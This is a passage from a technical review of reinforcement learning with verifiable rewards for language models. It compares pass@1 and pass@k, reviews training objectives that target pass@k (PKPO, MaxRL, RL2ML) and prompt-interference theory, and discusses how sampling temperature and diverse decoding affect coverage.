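The lead of 6.1 points over the trained model at k = 256 is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. The lead over the base model is not quite significant. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole solution, with the odds set to give the same pass@1, produced a pass@256 of only 61.5%, so the benefit depends on combining the models within a solution. Both models must run at every token, so the combination uses more computing than either model alone for the same number of attempts.

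This experiment shows that most of the gain in precision is possible without the trained model's full loss of coverage. But the result is not evidence that training created new solutions, because the mixture is a third way of generating text, with strengths neither model has alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's output distribution. Power sampling sharpens that distribution directly, without training. It draws whole solutions with probability proportional to their original probability raised to a power, here 4, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. In the two-token example from the first section, power sampling picks B, the start of the most probable answer, with probability 0.61, while sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.25 picks A with probability 0.84.

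Computing these probabilities would require listing every possible solution, which is infeasible, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of a solution and randomly keeps or rejects each change, favouring more probable texts. On MATH-500, this raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. With eight samples per problem, it solved 400 of the 500 problems, fewer than the 408 solved by ordinary sampling.

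Power sampling gave no consistent gain on the AIME. For 2024, it scored 9.6%, ordinary sampling 10.0% and greedy decoding 16.7%. For 2025, the scores were 13.8%, 9.6% and 13.3%, in the same order. Sharpening as tested here does not reproduce what reinforcement learning achieves on hard problems. However, the procedure may not have worked well on long texts, since it raised the share of AIME attempts that ended without an answer from 12% to 22%.

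### Reach or reliability

Whether a problem is out of a model's reach depends on how many samples one draws. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Reasoning* with factual questions that models had to answer without reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the greedy accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 30% to 46%. The researchers had removed test questions about facts that appeared in training, so the gain must have come from recalling facts the model already held. The untrained models often needed 16 or 32 samples to match one or two from the trained models, and by 256 samples they had usually caught up.

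Even so, the most useful training questions were those that a model had failed to answer in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the data, and training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Correct answers to some of these questions eventually appeared during training, and rewards then made them common. Turning a one-in-a-thousand success into the model's first choice is as good as a new ability for a user who samples only one answer, but for someone who draws thousands of samples and has a reliable checker, it saves computing without solving any additional problems.

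On this evidence, RLVR mainly affects how reliably models solve problems, though it sometimes extends the range of problems they can solve. Wu and colleagues found dozens of new answers in the model that had trained longest, and Wen and colleagues found higher coverage on programming problems. But in most of the models studied, losses at large k equalled or outweighed such gains, particularly after many passes over a narrow set of mathematics problems. It is therefore too strong to claim that RLVR never extends what a model can solve or that it must reduce coverage.

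Several of the apparent conflicts come from different measurements. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured pass@k only up to k = 10, before most of the curves cross. Yue and colleagues emphasised the net loss of solvable problems, while Chen, Zheng and colleagues also counted the problems that became solvable, so both sets of results can be correct.

The studies still disagree on two points. On the AIME, hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that base models reach many rare answers by sound reasoning, but Wen and colleagues found much less sound reasoning using an automatic judge. The hand checks covered only a handful of problems, and the judge was a model that can make mistakes. In programming, some trained models outperform their starting models at every k, while others fall behind. Skywork-OR1 has higher coverage than its starting model on contest programming but lost more answers than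 it gained across the wider tests by Wu and colleagues. This suggests that the result depends at least as much on the training data and the task as on reinforcement learning itself.

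## Training directly for pass@k

Plain RLVR optimizes pass@1, which often reduces coverage at large k. A developer who expects users to draw k attempts and check them can instead reward the model when at least one of k attempts succeeds. In most experiments this raises pass@k, but in several it also lowers pass@1, sometimes below the model's score before training.

### One reward for a group of attempts

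*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple version of the method. The model writes, say, 32 attempts at a problem, and the training program splits them into four groups of eight. A group's reward is 1 if any of its attempts is correct and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is pass@8. Every attempt receives its group's reward, so a wrong attempt gets credit when there is a correct one in the same group.

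Four groups give a noisy signal, so the researchers derived a formula that averages over every possible group of eight from the 32 attempts. The resulting advantage depends only on the number of attempts, the number of correct ones, and k.

Rewarding wrong attempts does not explain why the method works. When the researchers randomly rewarded 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong attempts in ordinary training, both pass@1 and pass@k got worse.

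### How much each problem counts

Write ∇p for the gradient of p, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises p fastest. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

On any single problem, training for pass@k therefore pushes the parameters in the same direction as plain RLVR, but by a different amount. At k = 8, the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ is about 7.5 for a problem with p = 0.01, 0.66 for p = 0.3, and under a millionth for p = 0.9. Plain RLVR gives every problem a weight of 1, so training for pass@8 gives more weight than plain RLVR to problems with p below about 0.26. A problem that the model solves nine times in ten gets almost no weight, because eight attempts are already nearly certain to include a success.

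Bayesian Boundary Gating uses the same weight, and Direct Coverage Optimization applies the idea to supervised fine-tuning.

A high weight does not guarantee a large update, since the model rarely samples a success when p is tiny. With 32 attempts per problem, the formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues gives the largest total update to problems with about 4 successes when k = 8 and 8 successes when k = 4. Under GRPO the peak is at 16. (The paper puts the k = 8 peak at a quarter of the attempts, but that is what its formula gives for k = 4.)

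### Pass@K Policy Optimization

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (PKPO), show how to train for any k up to the number of samples n. If c of the n samples are correct, each correct one receives a reward of k/n, and each wrong one receives

$$\frac{k}{n}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that k − 1 of the other samples, drawn at random, include a correct one. With n = 16 and k = 8, a correct sample always receives 0.5. A wrong one receives 0.23 if one of the 16 samples is correct, and 0.47 if four are. Learning depends on the gap between the two rewards, which shrinks from 0.27 to 0.03. The model therefore learns a lot from a problem it solves once in 16 samples, but little from one it solves four times.

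These rewards give the correct gradient on average. The proof extends the argument for the pass@k estimator, which averages over all subsets of k samples. Each subset has a value of 1 if it includes a success and 0 otherwise, and a sample's reward is the sum of the values of the subsets that contain it. The sum can omit the other subsets because their values do not depend on that sample, so their contribution averages to zero.

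In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis used a variant that also handles partial rewards, such as the share of unit tests a program passes. Within each subset, a sample's credit is the amount by which its reward exceeds the highest reward among the others. If answers are either right or wrong, a sample gets credit only when it is the only correct one in the subset.

They trained Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with 16 samples per problem. The table gives Gemma's percentage scores on MATH test problems, averaged over three runs.

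| Trained for | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| k = 2 | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| k = 4 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| k = 8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |

In each column, the model whose training k is closest to the tested k scores best. The same holds for Llama on MATH and for both models on HumanEval. But pass@1 falls steadily as the training k rises. The next table shows the change, in points, from training for k = 8 instead of k = 1.

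| Model and test | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | −1.6 | +5.8 |
| Llama, MATH | −2.5 | +5.1 |
| Gemma, HumanEval | −2.0 | +10.9 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −3.8 | +6.5 |

Each score has a standard error of 0.5 to 1 point, so the smaller drops could individually be noise, though all four differences are in the same direction. Llama's k = 1 results on HumanEval also look inconsistent. The second sample adds 0.07 points to pass@k, and each further sample can add no more than the one before it, so the third and fourth together can add at most 0.14, but the reported increase is 1.77. The scores may come from separate batches of samples or from different checkpoints. Either way, differences of a point or two in these results deserve caution.

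On harder problems there was no trade-off. Walder and Karkhanis also trained on the easier public part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. With plain training (k = 1), Gemma stalled and solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% when trained for k = 8. On test puzzles, training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@1 from 2% to 27% and pass@16 from 8% to 45%. Llama improved by similar amounts. When successes are this rare, giving them more weight can get learning started, which improves single attempts too.

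Walder and Karkhanis also tried changing k during training, using k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 after that. The final model had higher pass@k than the plainly trained one at every tested k above 1, with no loss in pass@1.

### A less noisy estimator

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, June 2026) identified a weakness in the variant that Walder and Karkhanis used. Max@k is the expected best reward among k samples, and it equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1. The PKPO gradient is correct on average, but no sample gets a negative advantage, because the advantage measures how much a sample improves on the best of the others, which is never less than zero. The advantages therefore do not average to zero, which adds noise to each update.

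The usual remedy is to subtract the average score of the other samples from each sample's score. Here that would bias the gradient, because the other samples' scores depend on comparisons with that sample. Takashiro and colleagues also remove the sample from those comparisons, and call the result a leave-two-out baseline. They prove that each sample's advantage then equals the average best reward of groups that contain it, minus the average best reward of groups that don't.

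Suppose one of four samples is correct and k = 2. Every pair that contains the correct sample succeeds and every other pair fails, so the correct sample's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. For a wrong sample, one of the three pairs that contain it succeeds, as do two of the three pairs without it, so its advantage is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The four advantages sum to zero. PKPO would give 1 to the correct sample and 0 to the others.

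By the end of training runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, estimated gradient variance was 77% lower than with PKPO. Averaged over five mathematics tests, pass@256 was 2.4% higher for that model and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive at very small k. The correction does not affect the formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues, which already gives the same advantages up to scale.

### Why pass@1 can fall

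Training for either pass@k or pass@1 can lower the other, even if both objectives push in the same direction on every problem. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace this conflict to the parameters that all problems share. A change to these parameters that helps with one problem can hurt another, which they call negative prompt interference. Pass@k and pass@1 weight the problems differently, so their update directions, averaged across problems, can be opposed.

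Suppose a model has a single adjustable parameter. Half the problems are easy, with p = 0.9, and a small increase in the parameter raises p by the same amount. The other half are hard, with p = 0.01, and the same increase lowers p by 0.4 times as much. The average gradient for pass@1 is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so training for pass@1 raises the parameter. For pass@8, the easy problems have almost no weight and the hard ones have a weight of 7.5, which gives a gradient of about −1.5, so training lowers the parameter. A decrease of 0.01 raises pass@8 by about 1.5 percentage points and lowers pass@1 by 0.3 points.

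For the general condition, write $J_1$ and $J_k$ for pass@1 and pass@k averaged over all problems, and w for a problem's weight. Let a be the problem's agreement score, the inner product of its own gradient ∇p with the average gradient $\nabla J_1$. The score is positive if improving this problem also tends to improve pass@1 overall, and negative if it tends to reduce it. The inner product of the two average gradients is the average of wa. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the average of a is $\|\nabla J_1\|^2$, so

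$$\langle\nabla J_k,\nabla J_1\rangle=\mathbb{E}[w]\,\|\nabla J_1\|^2+\text{cov}(w,a).$$

The first term is never negative, so the gradients conflict only when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. In that case, the problems with the most weight tend to be those with negative agreement scores. In the example, the first term is 0.34 and the covariance is −0.78, so the gradients conflict. If no problem has a negative agreement score, the gradients cannot conflict, however large k is.

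Barakat and colleagues also derive a value of k beyond which conflict is certain. Suppose a share q of the problems have agreement scores of −m or lower and success probabilities of at most ε, while all the others have success probabilities of at least δ, with δ above ε. Let G² be an upper limit on any agreement score. The gradients then conflict whenever

$$k>1+\frac{\log\frac{(1-q)\,G^2}{q\,m}}{\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\delta}}.$$

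With q = 0.1, G²/m = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is about 8. This result requires every strongly interfering problem to be harder than every other problem, which Barakat and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

They looked for interference in two distilled reasoning models on MATH problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they compared 464 easy problems (p above 0.85) with 86 hard ones (p below 0.10). Agreement scores were mostly negative for the hard problems and positive for the easy ones. The average score was positive with equal weights and negative with pass@k weights. The comparison left out every problem of medium difficulty and used only final-layer gradients, so it shows that interference exists but not that a full training set would produce a conflict.

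Barakat and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a training experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five independent runs, each on 2,000 MATH problems. They updated about 2.6 million added parameters and left the original ones fixed. They tested the model on MATH-500 with 32 samples per problem and measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is negative when the gradients conflict.

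| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07% | 83.80% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.79% | 84.48% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.19% | 85.01% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.46% | 85.03% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.67% | 85.45% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of error of 0.49 points. The tradeoff worsened during training. In the first 250 steps, pass@8 rose by 1.2 points and pass@1 fell by 0.9. In the last 250, pass@8 rose by 0.4 points and pass@1 fell by 1.5.

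These changes are relative to the starting model, not to a matching run trained for pass@1. Developers had already tuned the starting model for mathematics, so further training of any kind might have lowered its pass@1. But the cosine turned negative by step 125, when pass@1 had barely moved, which supports the interference explanation.

### Training for pass@k first and pass@1 afterwards

Chen, Qin and colleagues treat pass@k training as a preparatory stage. Their main test was Enigmata, a collection of puzzles that includes logic, arithmetic and code-breaking. They also trained an internal ByteDance model, Seed1.5-VL-Small, and tested it on two sets of problems with images. The table gives pass@1 and pass@k in percent.

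| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | Seed model, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 | 62.9 / 76.4 |
| Pass@1 only | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 63.7 / 78.9 |
| Pass@k only | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 63.0 / 80.0 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

Pass@k training followed by pass@1 training gave the best result on both scores for all three models. With pass@k training alone, the 32-billion-parameter model and the Seed model had slightly lower pass@1 than with plain training. On MathVision, one of the two image tests, the Seed model fell from 54.6% before training to 53.9%. The final stage of pass@1 training more than made up for these losses.

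The 7-billion-parameter model gained far more than the others, and much of the gain came from code-breaking puzzles. On these, its pass@1 was 1% after plain training, 14% after pass@k training, and 97% after pass@k training followed by pass@1 training. The larger model reached 96% with plain training alone. This suggests that pass@k training helped the small model find methods that the larger one could find without it, and that pass@1 training then made those methods reliable. The two-stage method raised the 32-billion-parameter model's pass@1 only 1.6 points above plain training. The tables don't list the number of training steps, so longer training may account for part of the differences.

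### Is pass@k a good objective?

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but unsuitable as a training target. On any one problem, the pass@k gradient is just the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a weight that depends on k and on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. When p is close to 0, the weight is close to k, but the samples will probably all be wrong, which makes the measured gradient zero. As p approaches 1, the weight approaches 0. Yu concludes that the objective gives no signal where exploration matters most, and that developers should reward exploration directly.

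The point about rescaling is correct, but pass@k is still a different objective from pass@1. Barakat and colleagues show that rescaling each problem's gradient can reverse the direction of the average gradient. The weight vanishes at high p by design, since someone who draws k samples gains almost nothing from further improvement there. This is a drawback only for those who also care about pass@1.

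Yu also proves that a model can lose one of two correct methods, much as in the theorem by Dang and colleagues. If the model uses the second method with a small probability ε, k samples include it with probability at most about kε, and training strengthens the first method instead. The gap between pass@k and pass@1 then closes only because pass@1 has risen, and both scores are close to 1 on that problem.

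The objection about problems with no successes is the strongest, and experiments support it. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it almost never solved. Training for pass@k did not make more of them solvable than plain training did, and larger values of k did worse. Showing the model the opening of a human-written solution during part of the training helped it solve about 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts, even without the hint. On competition problems, the method raised pass@1 from 48% to as much as 58%, and pass@16 from 77% to as much as 83%.

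This seems to contradict the ARC-AGI-1 results, where pass@k training got a stalled model to improve again. The reason may be how rare the successes were. With 16 samples, a problem with p = 0.01 yields at least one success 15% of the time, and one with p = 0.0001 only 0.16% of the time. Pass@k training can only amplify successes that the model already samples occasionally, and plain RLVR has the same limitation. Yu's objection is therefore a reason to add hints or other forms of exploration, but not to prefer pass@1 as the objective.

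Even as a diagnostic, pass@k needs a separate measure of diversity. Rath and colleagues object to the common practice of citing pass@8 or pass@32 as evidence that training has preserved a model's range of reasoning.

### Objectives between pass@1 and pass@k

Two proposals from 2026 combine pass@k for many values of k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the logarithm of p, which supervised training maximizes for a reference answer. Its series expansion is

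$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Since $(1-p)^k$ is 1 minus pass@k, the gradient of $\log p$ is the sum of the gradients of pass@k over all $k \geq 1$, each weighted by $1/k$. The method, MaxRL, stops the sum after $T$ terms. With $T = 1$ it is plain RLVR, and as $T$ grows it approaches maximum likelihood. A problem's weight is $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 |
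|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RLVR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 0.66 | 0.0000008 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | 14.9 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the overall scale of the weights, so the ratios matter most. A problem with p = 0.01 counts about 13 times as much as one with p = 0.9 under MaxRL, and over nine million times as much under pass@8. MaxRL therefore favours hard problems while still training the model to keep solving easy ones. GRPO's weight rises again as p approaches 1, which the researchers suspect contributes to the loss of coverage under GRPO.

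MaxRL makes a small change to the training program, dividing the sum of the successful samples' gradients by the number of successes instead of the total number of samples, as plain RLVR does. The researchers prove that with N samples this gives an unbiased gradient estimate for T = N. Drawing more samples therefore moves the objective closer to maximum likelihood, in addition to reducing noise.

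The MaxRL experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested on four benchmarks. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs. With a perfect verifier, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage. In a separate test, a 360-million-parameter model was trained on GSM8K for 50 epochs. GRPO reached its best pass@1 sooner, after about 10 epochs, but MaxRL overtook it at about 30 and kept much more of its coverage.

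*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) generalizes the approach by weighting each problem by roughly $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting γ = 0 gives plain RLVR, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and higher values favour hard problems even more. Like MaxRL, each version is a weighted sum of pass@k scores. For γ = 1/2, the weights on pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 are 1, 1/4 and 1/8. Zheng shows that the best γ depends on which score the developer wants to raise, how readily each problem responds to training, and noise, which grows when rare successes trigger large updates. The argument is purely theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that maximum likelihood is always the best compromise.

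### When to expect a loss at one attempt

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, asks when a model can improve on some problems without getting worse on others. In Liu's model, training only shifts probability between a fixed set of strategies shared by all problems. If each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, every shift lowers pass@1 on some problem. More generally, such a tradeoff is unavoidable exactly when the problems can be given positive weights that make the weighted sum of pass@1 the same for every strategy.

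The condition often fails. Suppose three strategies solve problem 1 with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.96, problem 2 with 0.9, 1 and 0.96, and problem 3 with 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Each strategy is the best one for some problem. But the third is nearly the best on every problem, so moving probability to it from the first two, in the proportion 3 to 2, raises the success rate on problems 2 and 3 and leaves it unchanged on problem 1.

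Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve goes beyond the theorem. The theorem assumes that strategies never improve, but real training can make a language model better at the individual steps of a solution. The result therefore applies only to training that redistributes existing skills.

Pass@1 is therefore most likely to fall when a model already solves many problems reliably and training on the remaining hard problems moves the shared parameters in the opposite direction. The model that Barakat and colleagues trained fits this description, with a pass@1 of 70% at the start. A large k raises the risk because it gives almost no weight to the reliable problems. Continuing to train after the gains in pass@k have slowed also raises it.

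The loss is less likely when the model starts with few successes, as on ARC-AGI-1 and for the 7-billion-parameter model on Enigmata, because its success rate is already low and it has many solutions left to find. For models in between, Barakat and colleagues recommend measuring the agreement scores of the hard problems before choosing k. Two datasets with the same average pass@1 can behave differently if training on the hard problems improves performance on the rest in one dataset but reduces it in the other.

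A developer who needs both scores can switch the objective to pass@1 for the last part of training, or use an objective such as MaxRL that never stops rewarding reliable answers. Switching worked for Walder and Karkhanis and for Chen, Qin and colleagues. Neither approach guarantees that pass@1 won't fall. Even MaxRL's milder weights can produce a conflict if the hard problems interfere strongly enough, so the developer still needs to measure pass@1 on held-out problems throughout training.

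## Experiments with decoding: greedy output, temperature and diverse sampling

After training, a user can still trade greedy accuracy against coverage by changing how the program selects tokens. Decoding experiments keep the model's weights fixed, so any difference in score comes from the decoding method.

### Temperature in a long answer

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one. Each solution begins with a choice between two methods, only one of which works, and continues with 100 routine tokens. The model gives the working method a probability of 0.9 on the easy problem and 0.1 on the hard one. At every routine token, it gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and each of ten wrong tokens a probability of 0.001. A single wrong token makes the answer wrong.

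| Temperature | Working method chosen, hard problem | No slip in 100 tokens | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 99.9% | 49.9% | 58.9% |
| 0.8 | 6.0% | 83.5% | 41.8% | 78.1% |
| 1.0 | 10.0% | 36.6% | 18.3% | 72.4% |
| 1.3 | 15.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 6.0% |

A higher temperature moves probability from the top token to all the others, good or bad. On the hard problem, this helps at the tokens that determine the method, but at routine tokens it only adds mistakes, which accumulate. If the mistake rate is 1% per token, only 37% of answers are still free of mistakes after 100 tokens. At temperature 1.3 the rate is 4.7%, which leaves almost none. Pass@1 is therefore best at temperature 0, while pass@16 is best at about 0.85.

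The example exaggerates the damage in that real models sometimes correct a slip, but understates it in that one slip can make the next more likely. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities as they raised the temperature. The entropy rose slowly at first and then sharply. When they made the model follow its own greedy answer, the entropy stayed low at the same high temperatures. Most of the jump therefore occurs because the model has to continue from the odd text it has already sampled, and little of it comes from the flattening of the probabilities.

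### Greedy accuracy compared with pass@1

In the example, greedy decoding gives the best single answer. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found a large gap between greedy and sampled accuracy in OLMo-2 1B, an open base model. With three worked examples in the prompt, its greedy accuracy on GSM8K was 0.423, about twice its pass@1 of 0.214 at temperature 1. However, 32 samples included a correct answer for 77% of a set of 512 questions.

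Hou then trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps. In one run, greedy accuracy rose by about 10 points, to 0.52, and sampled pass@1 rose by 26 points, to 0.47. The gap between the two scores narrowed as the model's token entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11, because greedy decoding and sampling produce similar outputs when a model is nearly certain of each token. Comparing the sampled score before training with the greedy score after it would give a gain of 31 points.

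Greedy decoding is less accurate than sampling for some reasoning models. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, once greedily and once with four samples per problem at temperature 0.6. The greedy and sampled averages differed by at most 1.7 points for the trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, the greedy average was 12 to 18 points lower in all but one version, where it was 10.5 points lower. Greedy scores also varied more across training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 9.6 points, compared with less than 2 for the sampled scores.

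Jiang and colleagues blame repetition for the problems with greedy decoding. On the training problems, about a fifth of each original model's greedy outputs ended in a loop that repeated the same text word for word. Each repetition makes the next one more probable, and greedy decoding never takes the less probable token that would break the loop. Once Qwen2.5-Math was in a loop, removing the question from its prompt hardly changed its predictions. DeepSeek-AI had dropped greedy evaluation partly because of repetition.

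But repetition can't be the whole explanation. The original Qwen2.5-Math looped about as often as DeepSeek-R1-Distill (21% against 23%), yet its greedy average was 2.9 points above its sampled one. Perhaps it looped mostly on problems it would have failed anyway. The comparison for DeepSeek-R1-Distill is also uneven, because its greedy answers were limited to 12,288 tokens and its sampled answers to 32,768. Some of the greedy failures may be long answers that were cut off at the limit.

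Greedy output can also change between runs when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tokens with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499, whose order a rounding difference can reverse.

### What a greedy score can rule out

Greedy accuracy has the advantage that a training method cannot raise it merely by making the model's probabilities sharper, because changing the temperature never changes which token ranks first.

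In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) use this to interpret their results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions and added a penalty on the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which pushes the model to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. The table compares scores without the penalty and with the best penalty for each measure.

| Benchmark | Greedy accuracy | Pass@1 at temperature 0.8 |
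|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.1% → 58.2% | 38.3% → 57.3% |
| MBPP | 52.7% → 57.1% | 42.2% → 52.4% |
| MATH | 42.0% → 47.2% | 37.0% → 46.8% |

The gains are about twice as large with sampling as with greedy decoding. Sampling from a sharper model at temperature 0.8 resembles sampling from the original at a lower temperature, so the sampled gains could in principle come from sharpening alone. Sharpening alone could not produce the greedy gains, which are evidence that the penalty also changed which tokens the model ranks first. The same inference applies to Hou's results, where sharpening may account for much of the 26-point rise in pass@1 but not for the 10-point rise in greedy accuracy.

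Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only single-answer scores, but a penalty that makes a model more decisive could well lower its pass@k at large k, as overconfidence did in the fine-tuning experiments.

### Choosing a temperature for k

On any one problem, the best sampling temperature is the same for every k, because pass@k rises whenever p, the probability that a single sample is correct, does. Across a whole benchmark, the best temperature depends on k only because p peaks at different temperatures on different problems.

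In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured where these peaks lie. They tested four models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on coding, mathematics and questions about what people in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question had a single peak. Where the greedy output was correct, p started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. Where it was wrong, p started at 0, climbed to a maximum and then fell, like the hard problem in the example. Some of these questions were still easy, because p peaked at a temperature just above 0. A little randomness was enough to get the model off its wrong greedy path, as would happen if greedy decoding had been stuck in a loop.

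To see which problems determine the best setting, suppose that a new temperature raises p by a small percentage. The effect on pass@k is then proportional to

$$k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1},$$

which is largest at p = 1/k. Orly and colleagues reach nearly the same result by asking how much one more sample adds. They define the hardness of a question as

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln(1-p)},$$

the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of success. An extra sample adds most when H = k. If k = αH, it adds $\alpha e^{1-\alpha}$ times that maximum, which stays above 37% for α between 0.16 and 3.15. At k = 16, this range covers problems with p between about 0.01 and 0.18. The model solves most easier problems at any sensible temperature and rarely solves harder ones.

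This would explain why the best temperature for Codex rose with k, if its harder problems had their peaks at higher temperatures.

Because problems differ, a mixture of temperatures might do better than any single one. Orly and colleagues computed the best possible mixture, and it beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most of this advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature for each k.

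This is because a mixture divides the samples between temperatures. Suppose two problems peak at different temperatures, and each has p = 0.05 at its own peak and almost 0 at the other's. With 32 samples, giving 16 to each temperature solves each problem with probability 0.56. An intermediate temperature with p = 0.03 on both problems solves each with probability 0.62, because all 32 samples count for both. When p is small, dividing the samples helps only if the peak p is more than twice the p at the intermediate temperature. Orly and colleagues found that questions of similar difficulty usually share a temperature at which p is at least half its peak.

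The tuning set does not have to match the eventual questions closely. When Orly and colleagues chose temperatures using heavily distorted mixes of easy and hard questions, about 90% of the distortions reduced performance by less than 10% of the achievable level.

Du and colleagues studied temperature for majority voting and best-of-k rather than pass@k. On MATH, low temperatures worked better with few samples and higher ones with more, with little further change beyond 32 samples. For 128 samples, they suggest temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. A fine-tuned model assigns less probability to irrelevant tokens, so it can tolerate a higher temperature.

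They also propose TURN, a method for choosing a temperature without labelled problems. It plots the logarithm of the model's average token entropy against temperature and picks the temperature at which the curve begins to bend upwards, just before the jump described earlier. For best-of-k, TURN adds 0.1 to this temperature, because best-of-k needs only one good sample and so bad samples harm it less than they harm voting.

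Too low a temperature wastes samples. *CarBoN* (2025) reports results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500 at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6. At the lowest settings, extra samples barely improved the selected answer, and at 1.6 accuracy dropped sharply.

### Pushing samples apart

Ordinary sampling draws each answer independently at any temperature, so a model can repeat the same mistake many times. Some methods use earlier samples to steer later ones. Because these samples depend on one another, coverage on a single problem can rise even while their average accuracy falls.

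Lamont, Walder and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch for Pass@k?*, built such a method for diffusion language models. These models begin with a fully masked text and fill it in over a series of steps, so a program can inspect the whole draft at each step. The method, Orthogonal Diverse Diffusion (ODD), works on a batch of 16 drafts:

1. It summarises each draft as a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, giving the highest probability of that token anywhere in the draft.
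2. It compares this list with the lists of all earlier drafts and finds the part that no combination of them can reproduce.
3. It adjusts the model's predictions to make that part larger. The push weakens in later steps, when the model is filling in details.

The researchers tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct on HumanEval and 200 GSM8K problems at six strengths of push. The table gives pass@16 in percent, with the best strength at each temperature.

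| Temperature | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, ODD | HumanEval, ordinary | HumanEval, ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0 | 79.0 | 19.5 | 41.5 |
| 0.5 | 74.8 | 87.8 | 33.5 | 48.8 |
| 1.0 | 81.3 | 87.9 | 42.7 | 51.3 |
| 1.5 | 83.4 | 88.6 | 41.8 | 51.6 |
| 2.0 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 7.7 | 40.2 |

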